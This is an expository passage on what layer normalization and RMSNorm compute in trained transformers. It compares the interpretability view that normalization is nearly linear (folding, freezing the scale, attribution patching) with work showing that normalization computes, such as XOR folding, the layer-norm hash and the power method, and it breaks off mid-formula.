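# What layer normalization computes in trained transformers, beyond rescaling

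## What layer normalization computes

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) is a neural network operation that shifts a list of numbers so that their average is zero, then divides them so that their standard deviation is one. A large language model typically contains dozens of copies of it or of a close relative. Its inventors wanted to make training faster and steadier, but researchers disagree about what it does in a trained model. Many in interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, treat it as a rescaling that they can mostly ignore. Others hold that trained models compute with it, and that it shapes what attention can pick out, turns extreme values into control signals, and sets how confident a prediction is.

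### The transformer around it

A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of d numbers and passes these vectors through a series of layers. *Instella* (2025) describes an open 3-billion-parameter model with 36 layers and a d of 2,560. In each layer, an attention sublayer moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward sublayer (often called an MLP) processes each token separately.

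Each sublayer adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all sublayers so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that a sublayer reads from through one matrix and writes to through another.

In attention, as described in *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score between token i and token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. A softmax exponentiates token i's scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output at token i is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights,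 so a higher score gives token j's value more weight. After the last layer, an output matrix (the unembedding) turns the final vector into one number per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

Normalization sits at the points where sublayers read. In the design called pre-norm, a sublayer f updates the stream x like this:

x ← x + f(LayerNorm(x))

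In pre-norm, the sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream, and the stream itself stays unnormalized. The original transformer used the opposite order, post-norm, which normalizes the sum: x ← LayerNorm(x + f(x)). Yang and colleagues say most builders abandoned post-norm because gradients exploded during training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) dates the move to 2018. It compares the two designs over hundreds of training configurations, at sizes from 4 to 134 million parameters, and finds that pre-norm scaled better over that range. Sebastian Raschka points out that two recent models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, depart from plain pre-norm, and Instella also normalizes the queries and keys.

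Pre-norm models need one extra normalization, between the last layer and the output matrix. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the vector there usually has a high variance because it accumulates the output of every block. Much of what follows depends on the fact that, with this final normalization, every component that takes input from the residual stream receives it normalized.

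### The operation, step by step

For a vector x with coordinates x₁ to x_d, LayerNorm first computes the mean and the standard deviation of the coordinates:

μ = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²) / d )

and then returns

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / σ + β

Here **1** is the vector (1, 1, …, 1) and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the model learns in training, with one entry per coordinate. Implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to keep the denominator away from zero.

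The close relative is RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, with r = √( (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d )

It usually has no bias either. Below, "scale" means the denominator, σ or r, and "normalization" means either operation where the difference does not matter.

Take x = (3, 1, −1, 5), with every gain at 1 and every bias at 0. The mean is 2, so centering gives (1, −1, −3, 3). The squares of those numbers sum to 20, a quarter of that is 5, and the standard deviation is √5, about 2.236. Dividing gives (0.447, −0.447, −1.342, 1.342). RMSNorm works on the original numbers, whose squares sum to 36, so it divides by √9 = 3. Here is what happens when one adds 10 to every coordinate, or doubles them all:

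| Input | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −1, 5) | (0.447, −0.447, −1.342, 1.342) | (1, 0.333, −0.333, 1.667) |
| (13, 11, 9, 15) | (0.447, −0.447, −1.342, 1.342) | (1.065, 0.901, 0.737, 1.229) |
| (6, 2, −2, 10) | (0.447, −0.447, −1.342, 1.342) | (1, 0.333, −0.333, 1.667) |

LayerNorm ignores both changes. RMSNorm ignores the doubling but not the shift. (With ε in the formula the invariance to doubling is only approximate, though for vectors of ordinary size nobody would notice.)

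*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes the same computation geometrically. The coordinates of x − μ**1** sum to zero, so its dot product with **1** is zero. Centering is therefore a projection that removes the component of x along the all-ones direction and keeps the rest. By the definition of σ, the remaining vector has length σ√d, so dividing by σ gives a vector of length exactly √d. In the example, d is 4, so the output has length 2.

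Before gain and bias, LayerNorm places every token on a sphere of radius √d inside the (d − 1)-dimensional subspace perpendicular to **1**. This removes the input's mean and length and keeps only a direction. Brody and colleagues derive from this that LayerNorm maps any plane containing the all-ones direction to just two opposite points, except for the all-ones line itself, where σ is zero. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias moves the ellipsoid's center. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that for RMSNorm, the ellipsoid is centered at the origin and the gain alone determines its shape.

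Division is the only nonlinear step, because the divisor depends on x. Centering multiplies by a fixed matrix, I − **11**ᵀ/d, the gain multiplies by a fixed diagonal matrix, and the bias adds a fixed vector. Doubling the input to a linear map doubles its output, and the last row of the table shows that this does not hold for normalization.

The division also makes parts of the vector interfere with one another, because anything that makes the vector longer shrinks the contribution of everything else in it. Suppose the centered vector in the example is the sum of two earlier sublayers' outputs, a = (1, −1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, −3, 3). After division by 2.236, a's contribution to the first coordinate is 0.447. If b doubles to (0, 0, −6, 6), the scale rises to about 4.301 and a's contribution falls to 0.232, although a has not changed and b is zero in that coordinate.

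### What folds into the weights

A linear step next to a weight matrix doesn't need to be separate, because one can multiply the two together in advance. Interpretability researchers call this folding. It keeps the model's output exactly the same and leaves one fewer step to analyze.

Gain and bias fold forward, into whatever reads the normalized vector. If z is the vector after division, and the next matrix W has its own bias c, then

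W(γ ⊙ z + β) + c = (W diag(γ)) z + (Wβ + c)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer with new weights and a new bias.

In a pre-norm model, LayerNorm's centering step can be moved into the weights that write to the residual stream. Jiang and colleagues do this by centering every token's starting vector, along with the columns and output biases of each matrix that writes to the stream. Centering a column means subtracting its own mean from each entry, so (3, 1, −1, 5) becomes (1, −1, −3, 3). They then replace every LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The mean of the stream after a sublayer is the mean before it plus the mean of what the sublayer wrote. Both are now zero, so the stream keeps a mean of zero throughout, and on a zero-mean vector the two normalizations are the same function. Removing the mean doesn't affect the rest of the model, because every component that reads the stream does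 so through a normalization that would have subtracted the mean anyway.

A pre-norm LayerNorm model of width d is therefore really a model of width d − 1 with one unused direction. Jiang and colleagues build a version that drops the last coordinate. Their conversions reduce running time by 1 to 10 percent. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, extend the method to arbitrary networks by tracing each LayerNorm's input backward. Multiplying by a number preserves a zero mean, as does adding zero-mean vectors, including in residual sums. Concatenation generally breaks the zero-mean guarantee, as does a nonlinear function such as ReLU or softmax between the last linear layer and the LayerNorm. Guo, Yue and colleagues report inference 2 to 12 percent faster with identical predictions.

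Any pre-norm LayerNorm model can be rewritten as an equivalent RMSNorm model, but the reverse is not true. In a model trained with RMSNorm from the start, such as LLaMA, nothing constrains the residual stream to have mean zero, so its all-ones direction can carry information. Whether subtracting the mean is useful in itself is a separate, disputed question.

The remaining step, division by the standard deviation σ, cannot be folded into the weights. Batch normalization, an older technique, divides by a standard deviation estimated over many training examples. That number is constant at inference, so the whole operation can be folded into the weights. LayerNorm computes a new σ for every token at every layer, so the model has to perform the division when it runs, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Elhage and colleagues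 note one exception. In models that keep position information out of the stream, the input to the first attention layer is a row of the embedding table, which has one row per vocabulary entry, so every row can be normalized ahead of time. After that, there are too many possible inputs to tabulate.

After folding, a sublayer's input is 1/σ times the sum of the centered embedding and the centered outputs of all earlier sublayers. Elhage and colleagues describe the remaining factor, 1/σ, as a variable reweighting of the paths that run through that normalization. Each token has one such factor, shared by all coordinates. Leaving biases aside, the attention score between query token i and key token j has both σᵢ and σⱼ in its denominator. Changing σᵢ scales all of the query token's scores together, which makes its attention sharper or flatter, while changing σⱼ affects only the scores that involve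 j's key.

### Where it came from

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) proposed the operation in *Layer Normalization* to shorten training, a year before the transformer existed. Batch normalization already did this for feed-forward networks, but it depends on the size of the batch and is poorly suited to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and would need separate statistics for every step. Layer normalization instead uses the mean and standard deviation over the units of one layer for a single example, so the computation doesn't involve other examples and is the same in training and in use. In recurrent networks, the summed inputs tend to grow or shrink at every step, which makes gradients explode or vanish, and layer normalization also counters this.

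Ba and colleagues normalized the output of a weight matrix, whereas pre-norm transformers normalize the input to one, so some of the properties in the 2016 analysis do not carry over. Ba and colleagues note that a model that normalizes only before the weights is no longer invariant to rescaling those weights. It is still invariant to rescaling the incoming vector.

Three years later, Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesized that centering was unnecessary and proposed RMSNorm, which cut running time by 7 to 64 percent across the models they tried, with comparable quality. For some years developers were split: the GPT models kept LayerNorm, while T5, Gopher, Chinchilla and LLaMA used RMSNorm. Language models have since converged on RMSNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek alongside LLaMA as RMSNorm families, and reports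 that classical vision transformers still use LayerNorm. Zhang and Sennrich argued for RMSNorm on the basis of speed, whereas Instella's developers cite better stability and convergence in training. Both methods divide by a measure of scale, but only LayerNorm centers, so a finding about centering in GPT-2, which interpretability researchers often study, may have little bearing on current language models.

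### Three questions

People who argue about what normalization "does" are often answering different questions.

Much of what layer normalization could compute can be worked out with pen and paper. Yang and colleagues describe a construction that compares two numbers by subtracting them and using LayerNorm to amplify the difference. A pair (δ, −δ) has mean 0 and standard deviation |δ|, so with ε at zero, LayerNorm maps it to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for any nonzero δ, however small. LayerNorm divides every coordinate by the same standard deviation, so the construction first has to clip all the other coordinates to size δ. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* goes further and argues that LayerNorm can serve as a general-purpose activation function, in place of functions like ReLU. These results show what LayerNorm can compute, but a trained network may not use it this way, because gradient descent may never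 find such a solution or the network may not need it.

To learn what normalization does in a trained model, researchers have to measure in that model how much the scale varies from token to token, which components change it, and what happens to the output when they hold the scale fixed. The answer can differ between models with the same architecture.

One can test whether models can do without layer normalization by removing it and letting them adapt. Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, which reduced accuracy slightly, and first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling." The later version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaces this with the more careful claim that LayerNorm is "not essential at inference" for comparable performance. The experiment supports the later claim but not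 the first, because the loss was measured after fine-tuning had changed the models. The original models may have relied on LayerNorm and then learned to manage by other means.

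## The view that normalization is nearly linear

Once centering, gain and bias are folded into the weights, the only part of layer normalization left is one scaling factor per token at each sublayer's input. Elhage and colleagues, who were reverse-engineering transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, ignored layer normalization on the grounds that it adds complexity and, "up to a variable scaling", merges into the adjacent weights. They also expected that batch normalization could replace it, which would remove the remaining nonlinearity. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that interpretability work often treats LayerNorm as a technicality that can be approximated as linear or ignored.

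### Why one component barely moves the scale

The main argument for this view is about length. The scale σ is the length of the centered vector divided by √d, so if the length changes by one percent, so does the scale. Suppose a sublayer adds a vector a to a stream x, both already centered. Let ρ be the length of a divided by the length of x, and θ the angle between them. Multiplying out the dot product of x + a with itself gives

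|x + a|² = |x|² + 2 x·a + |a|² = |x|² (1 + 2ρ cos θ + ρ²)

so the addition multiplies the scale by √(1 + 2ρ cos θ + ρ²). Here is what that comes to for a few sizes and angles:

| Size relative to the stream (ρ) | Orthogonal (90°) | At 60° | Aligned (0°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.5% | +5.4% | +10% |
| 0.3 | +4.4% | +18% | +30% |
| 1 | +41% | +73% | +100% |

If the added component is orthogonal to the stream, the middle term is zero and only ρ² remains, so a small component that is close to orthogonal barely changes the scale. A component aligned with the stream increases the scale by ρ.

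In high dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, a typical cosine is about ±0.036, which puts the angle within about two degrees of a right angle. An addition with ρ = 0.1 at such an angle raises the scale by between 0.1 and 0.9 percent. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda argues informally that vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal unless something correlates them, and that most of what is in the residual stream is unrelated to the computation being studied. Nanda therefore guesses that normalization doesn't matter much for small changes.

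The argument also holds for a component already in the stream, even though such a component usually isn't orthogonal to the stream, being part of the sum. Suppose the stream is the sum of 100 components of equal length, all orthogonal to one another. Each is a tenth as long as the sum and has a cosine of 0.1 with it. Removing one reduces the squared length by a hundredth, which lowers the scale by 0.5 percent, the same size of change as before.

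### The derivative

Calculus leads to the same place. Write y for (x − μ**1**)/σ, the normalized vector before gain and bias, and let δ be a small change in the input. Centering passes on δ minus its mean, while σ changes by y·δ/d. Putting the two together, the output changes by Jδ, where

J = (1/σ) (I − **11**ᵀ/d − yyᵀ/d)

This is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) uses it to work out how gradients pass through normalization. The paper's version of the formula keeps the small constant ε, which is zero here.

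The identity matrix I passes the change δ through, and the **11**ᵀ/d term is the centering step. Since y has length √d, yyᵀ/d is a projection onto y. Subtracting it removes the part of δ that points along y, because LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the vector's length. For RMSNorm, the **11**ᵀ/d term disappears and the root mean square replaces σ. Nanda compares the operation to projecting a point in the plane onto the unit circle, where moving the point sideways moves its projection but moving it directly outward does not.

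So near any given input, LayerNorm is approximately a fixed linear map with one extra direction deleted. For example, the vector (3, 1, −1, 5) from earlier has centered form (1, −1, −3, 3) and σ = 2.236. If we add (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1), which is orthogonal to the centered vector and a tenth as long, the linear approximation from the Jacobian gives (0.581, −0.581, −1.297, 1.297). The true output is (0.578, −0.578, −1.290, 1.290), which is half a percent shorter.

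The gradient of LayerNorm deletes two components of a vector, one along the all-ones direction and one along the centered input. Together these account for an average of only 2/768, about a quarter of a percent, of the squared length of a random vector in 768 dimensions. On this basis, *Observable Propagation* (2023) ignores both deletions and approximates the gradient as multiplication by the gain and by √d/|x|.

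### Freezing the scale

Researchers who want to know what each part of a model contributes usually take a more direct route. They run the model on a prompt, record the scale at every normalization and every token, and from then on treat the recorded numbers as constants. They call this freezing the scale, and Baroni and colleagues describe it as the most common way to deal with layer normalization. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a case study of an Othello-playing transformer, gives the reason for it: freezing leaves the computed result unchanged and makes LayerNorm a linear function of its input. If the centered stream is a sum of components c₁ to cₙ, then

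y = c₁/σ + … + cₙ/σ

and each component has a share of its own. The shares add up to the output exactly, however large or small the components are.

Multiplying each share at the final normalization by the output matrix gives the amount that a given attention head or MLP adds to the logit of each possible next token (the number the model assigns to a vocabulary entry before the softmax). This is usually called direct logit attribution. It measures a component's fixed-scale effect, meaning its effect with the scale held at its original value. A component's full effect also includes how its change to the scale affects everything else in the stream.

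Freezing the scale works better than the exact derivative J for dividing credit among the components of the stream x. Multiplying J by x gives zero, because lengthening the whole stream doesn't change the output, so the credit that J assigns to the components sums to zero. Freezing the scale removes the yyᵀ/d term and leaves (1/σ)(I − **11**ᵀ/d), under which the credit sums to the output y. The two maps differ only in how they treat the part of a component that points along the stream, which the frozen map keeps and the derivative removes.

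*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) defends freezing on similar grounds. When a researcher removes a component, the scale σ usually falls, so normalization amplifies the remaining components and partly compensates for the loss. Ordinary gradients include this compensation, which makes the component look less important than it is. Holding σ constant in the backward pass measures the component's contribution before any rescaling. The better measure depends on whether one wants to know what a component supplied or what the model would do without it.

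In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of more interpretable units, called features. For one prompt at a time, they then freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators. The only nonlinearity left is the features' activation function, so the input to each feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and leftover error terms. They draw these contributions as the edges of a graph, and have done this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the denominators were not frozen, the graph would be far harder to read, because every component would affect almost every later one through the denominator σ, as Baroni and colleagues point out.

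Ameisen and colleagues discuss seven limitations of their method. The first is that freezing attention patterns hides why a head attended where it did, which makes the graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts. None of the seven is specifically about freezing the normalization denominators, so they presumably expect to lose little by doing so. But freezing the denominators similarly hides any effect a feature has through changing the scale, because no edge in the graph represents it.

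### Where the approximation breaks

Nanda calls the normalization step "a particularly thorny non-linearity" and, in the next sentence, "almost linear". Both can be true, because how linear the step is depends on the size of the change to its input.

Nanda's own experiments had this problem. They use GPT-2 Small and pairs of prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is Mary, and the same sentence with Mary giving the bag, where the answer is John. Activation patching copies a single activation from one run into the other and measures how much the difference between the two names' logits changes, which takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. Nanda found the estimates good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers,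 but bad for the first MLP and for the residual stream as a whole. The failure near the last layer was surprising because little besides normalization and a linear map remains between there and the logits, yet normalization was enough to make the estimates bad.

Suppose the two runs have streams of equal length at an angle φ, with normalized vectors y and y′. Replacing the first stream with the second changes the output by y′ − y. The Jacobian estimate is y′ − y cos φ, because it omits the part of the change that lies along y. If the logit difference is −3 in the first run and +3 in the second, ignoring biases, the true change is 6, but at an angle of 60 degrees the Jacobian estimate is 4.5. Freezing the scale gives 6, provided the two streams are equally long.

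Nanda proposes treating the LayerNorm scale as constant in attribution patching. Nanda considers this principled if the model does not use LayerNorm as a nonlinearity to compute with, and "pretty broken if it does", but left open which is the case. Normalization is also not the only thing that makes attribution patching inaccurate, since the softmax in attention and the activation functions in the MLPs are nonlinear too. Baroni and colleagues found that the method was not significantly more accurate on their versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm.

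Freezing the scale also gives inaccurate results when the component being removed makes up much of the stream. In the earlier split of (1, −1, −3, 3) into a = (1, −1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, −3, 3), b accounts for 18 of the 20 units of squared length. With the scale frozen, removing b leaves a's contribution to the first coordinate at 0.447. When σ is recomputed, it drops from 2.236 to 0.707 and the contribution rises to 1.414, more than three times as much.

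A small component can also point along the residual stream. The argument from high dimensions assumes that components point in unrelated directions, but in trained models their directions are often related. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly promotes the correct next token, other components are probably promoting it too, so the head's output lines up with the rest of the stream and removing it shortens the stream noticeably. This is a problem for the near-linear view because the assumption is weakest for the heads that affect the prediction most, which are the ones people most want to measure.

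Another problem with the half-percent figure is that it compares the change in scale with the whole stream, whereas a researcher usually cares about one component. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 20, of which a head contributes 0.5. Removing the head with the scale frozen gives 19.5. If the scale also falls by half a percent, everything that remains grows by half a percent and the logit is about 19.6, so the change in scale has undone a fifth of the head's effect. For the heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues measured an average error of about half the size of the effect.

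### Near one input, or for every input

"Nearly linear" can mean that normalization is close to linear around each input, or that one linear map approximates it for all inputs. The length argument and the Jacobian support only the first claim, because the Jacobian's factor of 1/σ and the direction it removes both change with the input. If one token has a scale of 2 and another a scale of 20, normalization is close to linear around each, yet a vector that a head writes to both counts ten times as much at the first token as at the second. Rushing and Nanda write the logits as a matrix times the final stream plus a bias, and note that the matrix and the bias vary with the input. The shortcut in *Observable Propagation* likewise needs an estimate of the stream's length for the particular layer and set of prompts.

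The global claim holds only if σ is about the same for every token. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a theory of how signals travel through a transformer, treats σ as a constant when d is large, because an average over many similarly distributed coordinates is close to its expected value. If the coordinates were independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, σ would typically vary by only 2.6 percent at a width of 768.

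Variance is less uniform in trained models. In GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues find that it is consistently higher at the first token and at the end-of-text marker. Replacing every σ with a fixed number at once damaged the model irreparably, so they had to remove the normalizations one at a time. The claim that normalization is nearly linear everywhere is therefore false of GPT-2 as OpenAI trained it, though true of the versions they fine-tuned.

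The local claim is enough for attributing one prediction on one prompt, but not for reading a model's behavior directly off its weights. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which are meant to describe how strongly the two layers connect regardless of the prompt. The actual strength also depends on the factor 1/σ at every normalization along the path. They acknowledge that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare, and suggest training future models with batch normalization to avoid the problem.

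## The view that normalization is a working part of the computation

The near-linear view assumes that changes are small compared with the vector. When a change is as large as the vector, normalization bends straight lines into arcs, and a network can use this nonlinearity to compute. Winsor's 2022 post *Re-Examining LayerNorm* argues this using toy networks that contain only linear layers and normalization.

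### Folding a circle

Winsor sets aside centering, gain and bias, and asks what the remaining step, division by length, does after a linear layer has stretched or shifted the data. Suppose a network represents temperatures as points on a circle of radius 1, with the temperature in the first coordinate. Very hot is (1, 0), very cold is (−1, 0), and both (0, 1) and (0, −1) are typical. The task is to tell extreme temperatures from typical ones, but no straight line can separate them. Both pairs of points have their midpoint at the origin, so the origin would have to lie on both sides of the line.

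Now let a linear layer add 2 to the first coordinate, and then divide each point by its length:

| Point | Temperature | After adding 2 | Length | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | very hot | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | very cold | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | typical | (2, 1) | 2.236 | (0.894, 0.447) |
| (0, −1) | typical | (2, −1) | 2.236 | (0.894, −0.447) |

The two extremes are now at the same point, and a threshold of 0.95 on the first coordinate separates them from the rest. Winsor calls this folding and compares it to taking an absolute value. Stretching instead approximates the sign function. If the linear layer multiplies the first coordinate by 5, dividing by length pushes most points toward −1 or 1 in that coordinate, which sorts temperatures into hot and cold.

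Winsor also trained such networks. One that was three neurons wide and had two normalizations learned to separate two interleaved spirals. A deeper one, trained on a sphere divided into eight parts with neighboring parts in opposite classes, folded the sphere until a plane could almost separate the classes. So gradient descent can find these folds, at least in three dimensions and in a network with no other nonlinearity.

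### Any labeling of any points

The four temperatures are a rotated version of XOR, the textbook problem that no linear classifier can solve. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) solve XOR in much the same way. They also prove that for any m data points with any labels, a network of linear layers and LayerNorm can classify all the points correctly with only three neurons per layer and a number of layers proportional to m.

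Three neurons are needed because centering removes one dimension. With two, LayerNorm returns only the sign of the difference between their values. With three, it can project points in a plane onto a circle, as it does in Winsor's networks.

The proof for two labels works by merging points with the same label until the two classes are separated. A linear layer first places all the points on a line, for example at 0, 1, 4 and 6, with labels A, B, A and B.

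1. Take the leftmost point, 0, and the nearest point with the same label, 4. Their midpoint is 2, and each is 2 away from it.
2. Shift the line so that the midpoint is at zero, and raise every point to a height of 2. This gives (−2, 2), (−1, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 2).
3. Divide each point by its length and keep only the height. The heights are 0.707, 0.894, 0.707 and 0.447.

Both A points are now at 0.707, while the B points are at 0.447 and 0.894. A second round brings the B points together at 0.707 and moves the A points to 0.987. A threshold then separates the A points from the B points.

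Two points merge only if they are on opposite sides of the midpoint and equally far from it. No point lies to the left of the leftmost point, so no point to the right of its partner can merge with another. The partner is the nearest point with the leftmost point's label, so the points between them all have the other label, and points with different labels never merge. Each round reduces the number of distinct points by at least one, so m points take at most m − 2 rounds. With more than two labels, the method can confuse classes. Ni and colleagues add a step that prevents this, and the method then needs up to 2m LayerNorms.

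This is a theorem about memorization. Whoever builds the network chooses its weights knowing the points and their labels, and the theorem does not cover new points. Ni and colleagues call their capacity results very loose.

They also trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST images with random labels, so that only memorization could help. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier matched 18.5 percent of the labels, and stacks of linear layers and LayerNorm, each 256 neurons wide, matched up to 55.9 percent. The gain on MNIST was much smaller, from 15.4 to 19.4 percent. Networks with batch normalization in place of LayerNorm never beat the linear classifier, which makes sense because batch normalization is a linear step once training ends.

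Splitting a layer's neurons into groups and normalizing each group separately makes the normalization more nonlinear. A single LayerNorm has one scale for the whole vector, while g groups have g scales, each depending on fewer coordinates. Ni and colleagues measure nonlinearity by the sum of squared second derivatives, which is zero for a linear function. They prove that with groups of four, this measure is at least d/8 times as large as for plain LayerNorm, where d is the layer's width, or at least 32 times as large at a width of 256. They concede that the measure rests on intuition. In the experiments, though, an eight-layer network with 32 groups memorized every random label in both datasets. With 128 groups, performance fell sharply because each group had only two neurons.

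Ni and colleagues then tested networks on real labels. In an image network without activation functions, where normalization was the only available nonlinearity, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 39.3 percent with batch normalization to 62.9 percent with LayerNorm and 86.7 percent with LayerNorm in groups at each image position. Grouping strengthens this nonlinearity, but it made little difference in complete transformers, which also have a softmax and activation functions. A translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 35.01 to 35.23, and a small vision transformer's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 89.3 percent.

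### Comparing numbers across positions

Theorists who study expressivity ask which problems a transformer could solve with the right weights. They often answer by specifying the weights by hand, and some of these constructions use normalization as a step in the computation.

The best-known case is in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which studies transformers that write intermediate tokens before they answer. To simulate a computer this way, the transformer has to look up what it wrote earlier at a given memory address. Attention is suited to this lookup, but each address comes out divided by the current position. A head that attends evenly to i tokens computes an average, so a count of q becomes q/i. A count of 3 is 0.3 at position 10 and 0.15 at position 20, and the dot product of those two numbers can't be used to tell that they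 represent the same count.

The same kind of averaging can also produce 1/i. So each position has the pair (q/i, 1/i), which is (0.3, 0.1) at position 10 and (0.15, 0.05) at position 20. Both pairs point in the direction (3, 1), and only their lengths differ. Normalization removes the length. To keep centering from interfering, Merrill and Sabharwal add the negative of each number, so that the mean is zero:

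(q/i, 1/i, −q/i, −1/i) = (1/i) · (q, 1, −q, −1)

LayerNorm ignores the positive factor 1/i, so the result depends on q alone. Merrill and Sabharwal call it the layer-norm hash. Write φ(q) for it, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two hashes is

φ(q) · φ(k) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

The square of the denominator exceeds the square of the numerator by (q − k)², so the dot product is 1 when q equals k and smaller otherwise. If a query contains φ(q) and the keys contain φ(k), the positions where k equals q get the highest score, wherever they are in the sequence.

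With this lookup, Merrill and Sabharwal simulate any Turing machine, one generated token per step. Each token records what the machine wrote and how its head moved. To read a memory cell, the transformer computes the head's position as a fraction, hashes it, and attends to the latest earlier token with the same hash. Transformers with a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The extra power comes from the intermediate tokens, with normalization providing the memory access.

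The construction needs two things that standard language models lack, the first of which is attention that puts all its weight on the highest score. For q = 30 and k = 31, the dot product is 0.9999994, compared with 1 for an exact match, so an ordinary softmax would give the two nearly equal weight unless something magnified the scores enormously. Yang and colleagues point out that the gap shrinks as sequences get longer.

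The other is a linear projection before the normalization, which picks out the four numbers to be hashed. Standard pre-norm normalizes the whole residual stream, so everything else in the stream affects the divisor. A key whose residual stream vector is longer would get a shorter hash and a lower score, even if its count matched. Merrill and Sabharwal credit David Chiang with noticing that an earlier version of their definition did not match standard pre-norm. Models that normalize queries and keys, as Instella does, come closer to what the hash requires, because they normalize after a projection.

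### Which proofs need it

Yang and colleagues collect four ways to make a token attend to a chosen position among N, and only one of them uses normalization:

| Method | Width it needs | Uses normalization |
|---|---|---|
| A separate coordinate for every position | proportional to N | no |
| Nearly orthogonal vectors | proportional to log N | no |
| Layer-norm hash | constant | yes |
| Quadratic score | constant | no |

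The quadratic score is an alternative to the hash. If the position embedding contains both j and j², a head can compute 2qj − j², which equals q² − (q − j)². This score peaks at j = q and is at least 1 lower at every other position, a much larger gap than the hash provides. But Merrill and Sabharwal object to constructions that store an unbounded number such as i in the stream, because normalization keeps a transformer from representing it. The hash is therefore partly a way around a limit that normalization imposes.

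Many other proofs leave normalization out or neutralize it. Yang and colleagues describe the usual trick of storing every number next to its negative. This makes the mean zero, so LayerNorm can only rescale the vector.

LayerNorm's ability to amplify a tiny difference to ±1 matters because of a theorem by Hahn. The theorem assumes that the position embeddings are bounded and that the operations at each position are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the input. Under these assumptions, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes any activation by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. LayerNorm violates the continuity assumption only if ε, the small constant under the square root, is exactly zero. In GPT-2, ε is 0.00001, so LayerNorm turns a pair (δ, −δ) with δ = 0.0001 into about ±0.03, which is about 300 times larger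 than the input but still far from ±1.

The most recent work relies on normalization even less. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), Svete, Merrill and colleagues study which design choices affect what a transformer can compute when it has many blank tokens to use as scratch space. They find that numerical precision and depth matter, while width and the choice between soft and hard attention mostly do not. Most of their constructions leave out layer normalization. The exceptions extend Merrill and Sabharwal's later *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), which needs it for the hash. In other constructions, Svete and colleagues represent the position n that a token should attend to by the pair (√(1/n), √(1 − 1/n)), which has unit length without normalization because its squares add up to 1. This works because the designer of the position embeddings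 knows the target position in advance, whereas the hash is useful when the model has to compute that position as it runs.

### An algorithm learned by training

All of these programs are written by hand, but *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) proves that gradient descent learns an algorithm in a model with normalization. The task is to find the leading principal component of a set of data vectors, the direction along which their squared components have the largest sum. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix X, this direction is the eigenvector of XXᵀ with the largest eigenvalue. The power method finds it by starting from a random vector a, then repeatedly multiplying by XXᵀ and rescaling to length 1.

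Wu and colleagues use a looped transformer, which applies the same layer L times. They train it only to predict the principal component, with no mention of the power method. Training leaves a single quantity ρ that matters, and one pass through the layer turns a into

(a + ρXXᵀa) / |a + ρXXᵀa|

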